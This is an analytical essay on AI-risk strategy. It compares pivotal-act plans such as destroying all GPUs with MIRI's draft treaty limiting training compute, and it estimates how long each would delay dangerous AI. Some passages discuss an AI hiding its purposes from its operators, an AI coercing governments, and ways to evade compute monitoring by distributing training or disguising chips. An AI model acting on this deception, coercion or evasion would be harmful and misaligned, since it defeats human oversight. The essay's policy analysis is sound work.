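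If he is right, a narrow task helps because the operators can choose one that divides into pieces they know how to check. A defender of Yudkowsky's view would worry that the operators could approve every piece and still not realise what the pieces were for when combined. How serious that is depends on how good the AI is at hiding its purposes, and Christiano thinks researchers can study that kind of deception in advance, while the systems are still safe.

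### Reducing the risk in many small steps

Christiano's larger disagreement is with the idea that AI has to carry out a single decisive "pivotal act"; he considers that idea misguided. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively, for example by securing vulnerable computers and taking profitable opportunities first.

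Some invented numbers illustrate why many small improvements could be enough, and when they wouldn't be. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year. Humanity's chance of lasting ten years is then about 35%. If better security and alignment research cut the yearly risk to 2%, that chance rises to about 82% without anyone stopping a rival project. But if the risk then stays at 2%, the chance of lasting a century is only about 13%. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%, even though no one performs a pivotal act.

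The incremental plan can end the acute risk period if the yearly risk keeps falling until there is hardly any left. Its supporters expect the risk to fall, while Yudkowsky expects it to rise as weaker groups become able to build AGI. Neither prediction follows from the definition of a pivotal act.

Christiano agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this could happen abruptly, and that there may be no broad agreement about the danger until it arrives. In 2019 he was about 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the occasion, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. But he disputes the order of events. He expects AI to speed up alignment research substantially before any AI can overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology. By the time such nanotechnology is possible, he thinks other AI systems will have either transformed research or killed people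 in more ordinary ways. He grants Yudkowsky that faster research doesn't remove the problem, since it isn't obvious why AIs would solve alignment if humans can't.

A lot therefore depends on how quickly AI improves near the dangerous level. Aligned systems have time to do all the useful things on Christiano's list if progress takes years and many companies are at roughly the same stage. But if one project goes from modest ability to superintelligence in a few weeks, only something drastic would make a difference, and it would have to happen before then or succeed against a superintelligence.

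A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in between, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then jumps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. Plans that use AI to build up defences would require stopping just before the jump, when systems can do autonomous research but aren't yet much more competent than people. The commenter thinks the difficulty of stopping there matters for such plans. This is a particular problem for Christiano, because every leading developer would have to stop, not just the careful ones. His alternative to a pivotal act might then require a prohibition after all, although a looser and more temporary one.

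Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky dismissed ordinary politics too quickly. He argues that a person would need to be extremely confident about the details of the policy situation to prefer an overwhelmingly powerful AI company to traditional policy work, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence. Restricting powerful computers through normal politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still thought it was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was overall. MIRI's turn to treaties has since brought the two sides closer on this point, but they still disagree about whether one prohibition has to provide most of the protection.

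A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists requirements for a solution to alignment. Most alignment researchers accept some of these, such as the requirement that a solution be feasible. MIRI adds that developers must be able to perform a pivotal act safely with the AGI, a requirement the textbook describes as somewhat more controversial.

### Whether the tidy problem is the easier one

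In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the critic who wanted to drop the term also objected to how planners arrive at a narrow mandate. The critic calls it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a neat one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the risk from AI is complicated and ambiguous, the critic argues, while finding one act that stops every rival is a clear task that lets people invent stories about nanomachines. The critic thinks planners have replaced a problem on which many people could make gradual progress with one that nobody may be able to solve.

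The critic thinks that once planners divide actions into pivotal and not pivotal, they start dividing other things in two. They divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform a pivotal act and weak ones that can't, and then count research tools only if they work on strong systems. A method for seeing what is going on inside an AI might be very useful even if it works only moderately well on moderately strong systems, but this scheme leaves it out. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act would work, because it depends on a sharp line between acts that stop every rival and acts that achieve nothing important.

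The defender, again apparently Bensinger, denies that the reduced problem is harder. He thinks its difficulty is easier to see and feel because the planner has had to say what happens and in what order. People who stay vague never have to face the tradeoffs, so their plans feel more hopeful without being any better. He concedes that becoming concrete too early is a mistake, but thinks people who try to do good with their careers and money have mostly made the opposite one. He also says flatly that humanity will die unless somebody uses a new technology to keep AGI from proliferating. If that is true, the reduced problem is unavoidable, however hard it is.

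Another participant, who admits to being confused about pivotal acts in general, thinks the concept still identifies something important. In their view, many plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if combined. The critic agrees that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies, but disagrees that small changes generally fail to add up.

The critic has no rival plan of the same detail, which makes it harder to choose between the two positions. The critic proposes looking for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, culture or the practical usefulness of a technique, and for people and institutions able to apply them. For instance, a company might invest in alignment because its products work better that way. This is a reasonable way to look for useful work, but it doesn't explain how the yearly risk gets close to zero, or what happens if a company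 finds that an unsafe product works even better.

The critic expects the pivotal-act approach to fail, at least for now, but is happy for somebody to pursue it and wants many other people to try something else. A ban on rival AGI could then be one of several layers of protection. It would have less to accomplish, because a project that slipped through would still face other defences. But its supporters could no longer argue that this one rule ends the emergency, which is their simplest reason for ignoring everything else.

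## Whether disabling every advanced chip would be enough

If any single act could enforce the ban on rival AGI projects, it would probably be destroying all the hardware they need, which Yudkowsky calls "melt all GPUs". Even if an aligned AI did this overnight and hurt nobody, the ban would last only until somebody had enough hardware again. How soon that happened would depend on things the act leaves alone, such as factories, engineers and governments.

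### What Yudkowsky claims for the example

Yudkowsky uses the example only to convey how much power an AI would need. His main objection to carrying it out is that the AI would be needlessly hard to align. In reply to a reader's question, he also admits to a political problem. Even if somebody solved alignment, he doesn't see how a project would get into a position to act "in anything like the current world". He can't picture the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He thinks this problem looks a lot less impossible than alignment, but he doesn't know how to solve it either.

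He also counts whatever people must do afterwards to "prevent things from falling over" as part of the difficulty of a pivotal act. Another commenter recalls that he wants planners to account for how existing political entities would react. By this standard, destroying every GPU would fail if governments then replaced them.

His readers disagreed about whether he meant one event or a permanent condition. The writer Gwern, replying to snimu in *All of snimu's Comments + Replies*, a collection of LessWrong exchanges, thought he meant that the AI would keep destroying GPUs whenever people made them. Another reader had assumed a single burn, but agreed that the persistent version would be strong enough and added that it would require extreme capability. Both versions begin with the same burn, but the single burn is the better test of a narrow act because the enforcer has to do less.

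### What survives the first night

If every advanced chip were disabled, nobody could continue training a large AI model. This would also hurt many people who never wanted to build AGI, because businesses use the same chips to run supply chains and organise their work. One commenter describes the choice of targets as a curve that runs from destroying no computers, which doesn't delay AGI, to destroying all of them, which suspends it indefinitely. Everything in between causes some delay and some economic damage.

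Disabling every advanced chip would leave almost everything people need to make more, including the factories, the designs and the engineers' knowledge. Published research on algorithms would also survive. So would trained models, which are files on ordinary storage, although hardly anyone could run the largest ones at a useful speed.

Governments would respond at once. They might try to seize the project responsible, and whether or not they succeeded, they would want their chips back, probably more than before. Before then, a government could doubt that AGI would ever matter much to its security. Now it would know that someone had used an AGI to destroy valuable property in every country, and that no other government had anything comparable.

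### How long the delay would be

If the enforcer destroyed every AI chip but no factories, the world would replace the lost chips in about twelve months. This rough estimate assumes that the world's stock had been doubling every year, that manufacturers go on expanding at the same pace, and that no chips wear out. At that pace, the factories would make as many chips in the following year as the enforcer had destroyed.

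The delay to a dangerous project might be shorter than that. Suppose somebody could build a dangerous AGI only once the world had *K* times as many chips as it has today (*K* ≥ 1). Without intervention, the world would reach that point after log₂ *K* years. If the enforcer destroyed today's chips, the world would reach it after log₂ (*K* + 1) years. The delay shrinks as *K* grows, because today's chips will be a small part of the stock a few years from now.

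Destroying the advanced factories as well would add the time it takes to build new ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about three and a half years to build its first factory in Arizona and reach volume production, from 2021 to late 2024. The last column of the table assumes that all production stops for that long, then resumes at its old rate and grows as fast as before.

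| World stock of AI chips at which somebody could build dangerous AGI | Delay if only the chips are gone | Delay if the advanced factories are gone too |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of today's | 4 weeks | 3 years 7 months |
| Today's | 12 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Twice today's | 7 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Eight times today's | 2 months | 3 years 8 months |

In the first row, dangerous AGI is already within reach, and the first new chips go straight to whoever wants to build it. A pivotal act is most urgent in this situation, but destroying the chips alone delays dangerous AGI by less than a month.

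These delays could be longer. A commenter on Critch's post, citing experience with hardware projects, puts the time from raw materials to finished chips at 14 to 24 weeks. Customers don't normally notice this delay because factories keep their production lines full. If the half-made chips survived, deliveries would hardly pause, but if the enforcer destroyed those too, customers would wait another three to six months. TSMC also built its Arizona factory in peacetime, with its suppliers intact. If all countries started rebuilding at once, they would compete for the same specialised machines and experienced engineers, and the work could take much longer than three and a half years.

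Other things would shorten them. Companies keep spare components in storage, as the same commenter points out, and a search that missed a few warehouses would give their owners a head start. Frightened governments might also pay almost anything to speed up the work. And algorithms would keep improving. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a project that waited four years would need only a sixteenth as many chips. That rate is another assumption. Researchers without GPUs would still make progress, though presumably more slowly because they couldn't test their ideas at scale.

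On these assumptions, destroying the chips gains a year at most, and destroying the factories too gains four or five. If construction took twice as long, destroying both would gain about eight years, still short of the ten that one participant in the earlier discussion hoped to spend on alignment.

### The dispute under Critch's post

In the LessWrong discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, readers raised the same difficulty without any arithmetic. A participant whom Critch addresses as John argued that a project acting alone was far more likely to carry out a pivotal act than all the major governments acting together. Critch objected that John was ignoring the period before the act, when the intention would spread fear and panic among other laboratories and institutions. John replied that aiming to act alone would still raise the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even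 after allowing for how others reacted to the intention.

Another commenter asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would consider the team an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their factories and carry on, more hostile and more inclined to race than before. To prevent this, the team would need an AI able to defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing afterwards, the team would have to replace existing governments, take them over or win their support. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. An AI brilliant only at engineering certainly couldn't do it. If the commenter is right, acting alone loses its claimed advantage over persuading governments.

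The respondent agrees that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from building new ones, but suggests that military power might not be necessary. An AGI could produce propaganda that turned people against AI development without antagonising their governments, or it could leave behind something long-lasting that destroyed GPUs and did very little else. The respondent offers these as directions to explore and says they aren't meant to be realistic.

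The first commenter was not reassured, and replied that propaganda powerful enough to change every government's policy would be another way of governing the world. People "would just figure out ways to evade" whatever definition of a GPU the long-lasting GPU destroyer used. The commenter also asked why, if this general approach could work, nobody had ever described a version that seemed likely to. MIRI might be keeping a good plan secret because publishing it would be dangerous, but an outsider also has to consider that MIRI might be deluding itself.

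A third participant agreed with much of this and thought it explained Yudkowsky's pessimism. On this reading, he expects humanity to fail at coordinating and also thinks no weak pivotal act is safe to carry out, so an objection to melting GPUs would be one more reason to expect disaster rather than a refutation of his view. That position is consistent, but it doesn't support the hope that destroying chips would be enough.

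### What counts as a GPU

The threat of evasion is serious because "GPU" is a commercial category, not a measure of danger. GPUs began as chips for drawing computer graphics and turned out to be good at the repetitive arithmetic that AI requires. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can do the same arithmetic, usually more slowly. In the thread where Yudkowsky defended his example, one commenter recalls research in which a large group of CPUs competed well with the GPUs of the time. The researchers all worked for Intel, a CPU manufacturer, and the commenter acknowledges that they had a reason to want that result.

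The same commenter expects chip designers to work out which features led the enforcer to destroy GPUs but spare CPUs, and then to design AI chips that resemble CPUs in those respects. To guard against this, the enforcer might have to destroy many more kinds of chip from the beginning, which would cause more economic damage.

A limit on computing power would be harder to disguise. Another participant wonders whether the plan is to destroy every computer that can perform more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, but notes that the enforcer would have to recognise what a computer is and that people can split a calculation among many machines. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. A thousand machines that each run at a thousandth of the limit have, in theory, the same total power as one machine at the limit, although communication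 between them uses up some of it. A limit on individual machines would not cover them, so the enforcer would also have to watch what people did with their networks.

In the exchange with Gwern, snimu suggests that if a hardware trend continues, the difference between GPUs and CPUs will soon stop mattering. Gwern accepts that with enough CPUs and money, someone might eventually build an AGI without using anything the enforcer calls a GPU, but he thinks this would take a long time. He also thinks it is unreasonable to require that a pivotal act guarantee safety for a billion years, since hardly anything would then qualify.

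He is right that a loophole doesn't make a rule useless. A rival who has to use slow, expensive hardware may lose many years, and a delay that long can be valuable even if it isn't permanent. But whoever enforces the ban has to notice when building AGI on such hardware becomes affordable, and then change the definition. The persistent version of the act therefore works as long as somebody keeps it up to date. One of Yudkowsky's defenders says much the same, granting that the enforcer might need "additional moves to keep the table flipped" but saying it would be able to make them.

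### One rule can need many powers

A team that needed to destroy chips only once could, in principle, do it and disband. To make the ban last, someone would have to keep searching every country for forbidden hardware, decide whether each new kind of machine counts, and stop people who keep building it. States usually divide this work among intelligence services, regulators, courts and police. The enforcer would need some version of all of them, or an AI that could replace them, for as long as anyone might want to build AGI.

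Prohibition in the United States shows that a narrow ban can require broad powers, even when the product is much less dangerous than AGI. The ban, which began in 1920, covered only the trade in alcoholic drink. To enforce it, the government had to decide how much alcohol made a drink illegal, make exceptions for medicine and industry, raid hidden bars and patrol the coast for smugglers. This required powers over doctors, chemists and boats.

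It is therefore a mistake to judge how limited an enforcer is by counting the things it prohibits. Replying to a reader who expected the authorities to arrest the team, Yudkowsky remarks that if an AI could find and melt all the world's GPU farms, it would probably be "not very much harder" to have it melt other things, or credibly threaten to. This answers the objection well, since few governments would attack somebody who could disable any object they owned. But the same ability would let the enforcer coerce every government about anything, and only its own restraint would keep it to AI.

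An AI with a permanent job may also be harder to align than one with a task it can finish. snimu imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to minimize the number of GPUs in the world. Because people build GPUs, it would conclude that its best option was to wipe out all intelligent life. MIRI would reply that nobody should build an AI that pursues one quantity without limit, and that a task-directed AGI is meant to avoid this. But that protection is weaker when the task has no end date. An AI that only has to destroy a known set of chips can switch itself off afterward. If it also has to prevent people from ever replacing the chips, it must keep anticipating what those people will do next and has a continuing reason to interfere with them.

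Some of this power would be unnecessary if governments agreed with the ban. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody with unlimited ability of either kind could do without the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. Melting every GPU relies mostly on technical ability, so the AI would have to impose the ban on any government that didn't consent. A treaty to monitor chips relies more on political ability, since member states would let inspectors in.

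A large state could begin without an AGI, because it has the power to close or destroy chip factories. When one commenter suggested that the United States could bomb the advanced factories now, the respondent was fairly optimistic about pivotal acts that don't rely on AI, but questioned what would have to change before the government would do it and how it would maintain its legitimacy. A more capable AI would not necessarily settle these political questions.

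Another critic of pivotal acts argued that they try to turn a political problem into a technological one. "Do not build AGIs" restricts people's freedom, and the critic saw only two ways to impose it. A majority can agree to the rule and enforce it on the rest, or a minority with overwhelming power can force everyone to comply. The critic considered a pivotal act to be the second way, and the tool that carries it out to be a weapon even if it never kills anybody. The person defending pivotal acts broadly accepted this description, but replied that any government strong enough to prevent people from training an AI across thousands of home computers also seemed quite authoritarian. The critic agreed that all the options were bad. They ended up comparing the powers that each plan would need, which is a better basis for choosing between the plans than the length of the rule.

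### What a few years could be worth

In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one defender of pivotal acts answers the rebuilding argument by saying that a delay doesn't have to last forever if somebody has a plan for using it. The defender still prefers acts that allow as long a delay as people need, because plans often assume that researchers will be able to do something very new within a fixed number of years, and in the defender's experience such assumptions often prove wrong. The defender adds that Yudkowsky's own examples, as far as they go, are meant to provide an open-ended delay, which fits Gwern's reading of the GPU example as a persistent act.

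One participant proposes delaying AGI by ten years and using that time to solve alignment. They expect alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not easy enough to solve in six months, which was the lead they thought OpenAI had over everybody else at the time. Other people who talk about delaying AGI seem to have thought about this less. Another participant says they told some of these people in person that a delay also needs a second step, and that this appeared to be news to them.

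The ten-year plan has a sensible structure, but it fits badly with destroying every advanced chip. On the estimate above, destroying them once would provide at most five of the ten years. If alignment becomes easier once researchers can study something close to AGI, it would also remove the chips they need to run it. They could still work on theory and small models. To do more, they would need an exemption from the ban, and the enforcer would have to decide who got one and check that they used their chips only for safety work. The most likely holder of an exemption is the enforcer itself, which already has an AGI and would then be the only one able to improve it.

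A delay can also leave the world in a worse position when it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes this criticism of a plan to hold back superintelligence by international agreement. The "dry tinder" is the computing power and software that could feed a sudden, software-driven rise in AI ability. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would acquire enough of both to set off such a rise. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. Governments that feared this would be tempted to go first, and if the agreement broke down, the race would be much faster than if they had never paused.

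Destroying the chips would remove most of the accumulated hardware, at least for a while, and to that extent it is safer than a pause during which people keep making chips. But people could make new chips after a single attack, and by then researchers may have found better algorithms. The first project to rebuild could move faster with the same number of chips than anyone could have before. If several countries rebuilt at about the same time, each would have reason to fear that another was slightly ahead, and the memory of the attack would make it harder for them to trust one another.

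Forethought grants that this drawback will seem small to someone who is very pessimistic about what happens without a pause. MIRI's leadership, which puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene, would gladly accept a dangerous race in five years to avoid a fatal one now. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would find that trade much less attractive, because a hurried race after the delay could easily be riskier than the one it replaced.

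## The treaty version of the ban

A treaty could stop dangerous training runs without destroying any chips, but rival governments would have to cooperate for years. For most of its history, MIRI thought such cooperation was too unlikely to plan around.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

Until 2023, MIRI put much more hope in an aligned AGI than in diplomacy as a way to stop other AGI projects. But in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and there seemed to be even less time.

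The public's reaction was a more pleasant surprise. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, began to warn of extinction. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking his guests, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

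MIRI therefore made an international halt its main objective, ahead of its own research. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical ability to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field.

MIRI's eight steps from 2017 relied on a limited AGI to end the acute risk period, and a treaty now takes its place. The purpose is still to gain time, but Yudkowsky and Soares now think people should not attempt alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence. They want to use the time to find ways to enhance human minds or upload them, so that smarter people can do the work. A ban that lasted until then could easily have to stay in place for decades.

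Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. One MIRI member thought the organisation was still best at research, and expected more from technical arguments aimed at AI companies and government scientists than from new regulation within three years. A reader of MIRI's announcement feared that it would gain little political influence and still discourage people from working on alignment. MIRI's staff have since tried to combine technical and policy work, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted contains a lot of engineering detail.

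### What people could still train

The draft measures a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. People could do runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, provided they followed the treaty's other rules. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

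Companies were already exceeding the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 somewhere between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep running those models, but nobody could legally train an equivalent from scratch. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because algorithms will probably have improved by the time any treaty takes effect. They cite a precedent from 1922, when the naval powers agreed to limits that required them to scrap dozens of their largest warships.

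They would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation it uses, but inspectors can measure only the computation in advance. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medicine and safety testing, including for runs above the limit.

A second rule would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep the hardware in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. The rule applies to chips in one building, chips with fast connections between them, and chips that people have "networked to perform workloads together", so as written it also covers a project linking thousands of home computers.

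### What sixteen chips can do

The hardware rule is supposed to make breaking the training limit impractically slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision, and training typically uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four years. Scher and colleagues give a week and two years because they assume a less precise number format that lets the chip work twice as fast. On either assumption, somebody with a legal number of chips would need a week or two to reach the level where supervision begins, but years to reach the prohibited level.

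A larger, hidden cluster could do it much sooner. The table uses the drafters' faster assumption and their schedule for finding clusters once the treaty is in force.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters of this size | How hard the drafters expect this to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
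| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

The deadlines closely match the times for clusters of these sizes, but some clusters of sizes in between could break the limit long before their deadline. A cluster of 900 chips could do so in 13 days, and the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. The treaty text is stricter than this schedule, giving governments 120 days to locate and declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. The drafters apparently don't expect governments to meet that requirement in full.

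A single breach might not matter much at first, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms of 2025 would be weaker than many already in use. Hidden clusters become more threatening as algorithms improve, or if someone combines a large number of chips.

### Finding the chips and watching them

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine TSMC needs. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. The United States and China could also cap yearly production, so that no country stockpiles chips and then leaves the treaty.

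To find chips that companies have already sold, governments would go through sales records, require owners to report their chips, and interview the technicians who install data centres. Satellites can detect large facilities, their power lines and their waste heat. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum in other member countries. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips would still matter after a few years of heavy production of new ones, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

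The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the treaty, estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By the team's figures, 100,000 of these chips working together could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. They would be hard to hide in one place because they would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Spreading them over many buildings would make them harder to find but would slow training. The team returned to this problem in April 2026 with a post on catching illegal training runs distributed across many sites.

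Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. With present methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would let people use an AI but not train a new one. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. Controls built into the chips might eventually let inspectors do most of this remotely. The drafters think a version secure enough to use between rival states is two to five years away, and they want people on site until then. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

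All this is designed to catch training. Checking that nobody is using a finished AI for forbidden work, such as finding better training methods, is much harder. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter. Once models are good enough, inspectors would have to monitor what every large AI is asked to do, which is far more intrusive. This is one reason they oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger before agreeing to a halt.

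If a country suspects a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The treaty allows up to 20 of these per country each year. But each inspection requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The two would therefore have to monitor each other mainly with their own satellites and spies, as the Americans and Soviets did during the Cold War, although a forbidden computation is much harder to recognise from space than a missile silo.

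### How a rule about chips becomes a rule about research

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a dangerous AI today, but suppose it is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the limit after log 1,000 ÷ log *r* years. The last column shows when it would fall to 10²² FLOP, below which nobody needs permission.

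| Yearly gain in efficiency | Requirement falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requirement falls to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

If the computation needed to build the dangerous AI falls to 10²⁴ FLOP, a project could fit under the limit, although inspectors could still refuse permission. If it falls to 10²² FLOP, someone with 16 H100s could build the AI in about two weeks without a visit from an inspector. Building it would still be illegal, because the treaty forbids superintelligence however little computation it takes, but the rule about chips would no longer help prevent it.

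A different starting assumption would change these dates but not the pattern. If a dangerous AI needed 10²⁸ FLOP, the slowest rate would allow about two more years and the fastest about seven more months.

The rates are in dispute. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The two highest come from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included later stages of training, and fitted a line through the models that achieved the most for their computation. Six falls between these. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that the computation needed for a given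 ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how uncertain the measurements are. One of its methods measures how much less computation newer models needed than older ones of similar ability. Another measures how much more able newer models are than older ones that used similar amounts of computation. By the second method, yearly progress ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale of ability, depending on which group of models is compared.

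Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepts that a factor of three is too low but thinks the MIRI team's method is unreliable. Other readers have pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on published tests, and that test questions leak into training data, both of which would make recent progress look faster than it is. In the exchange with Shah, the MIRI post's author gave his own estimate as a factor of 10 to about 30 a year. At that rate, the dangerous AI would come under the limit in two to three years.

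The high figures may also overstate how fast progress would be under a successful ban, though it is difficult to say by how much. They measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, often by learning from the leading model's methods or training on its answers. Under a successful ban, nobody would have built the dangerous AI, so developers would have no such model to learn from.

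Even at the lowest rate, the hardware rule's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three years to give the same protection. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), gives a larger example, in which training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also give about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

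They conclude that the treaty must also restrict research. If it only stopped training runs from growing, AI could still improve through better algorithms, sometimes suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. A jump like that could undermine the limits before anyone had time to change them.

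Limiting chips might slow research anyway. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Researchers with only small clusters might never find the next transformer, or might find it and not notice how good it was. If this holds, the hardware rule would already slow some of the research that the research rule is meant to restrict, so governments could start with a milder research rule. But many small improvements could still add up to steady progress, and someone could still develop a new kind of AI that needs very little computation.

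### What researchers could no longer do

The draft restricts research into four things: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. The treaty's technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Member countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on medical diagnosis, new materials or robots for a particular job would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

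That last condition may be hard to apply. Epoch AI suggests that most of the efficiency gains may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. The draft partly covers this, because inspectors would have to approve how data is selected and produced for medium-sized runs. But a company that collects excellent scientific explanations to train a chemistry tutor might also be producing the data a general AI needs. Officials would have to judge which research the company was really doing, and they would face many such cases.

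To enforce the rules, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are critical, perhaps a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff they estimate work at the top AI companies. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge. Governments would easily notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished into a military base, but the drafters admit that a handful of people trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

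Governments have restricted research before. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. The United States also controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and gave up most of those controls in 1996. Encryption is the less encouraging precedent for the treaty because, like AI, it was software that people could copy for free and had many commercial reasons to want.

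The treaty has one purpose, but its rules extend to universities, publishing and chip design. Someone who supports a narrow mandate because it would interfere with little else has more reason to look first at the research rules than at the numerical limits. The drafters call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them because they can't see how the ban would last otherwise.

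### Breaking the treaty and leaving it

If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there were no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These include hacking the project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or replace a government, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

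States already do some of this. The drafters mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The drafters put protective actions in writing because they believe a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. If China suspected a secret project in Nevada, or the United States suspected one in Sichuan, an air strike could start a nuclear war despite the promise not to retaliate. For these two leading members, early detection therefore matters much more than the right to attack.

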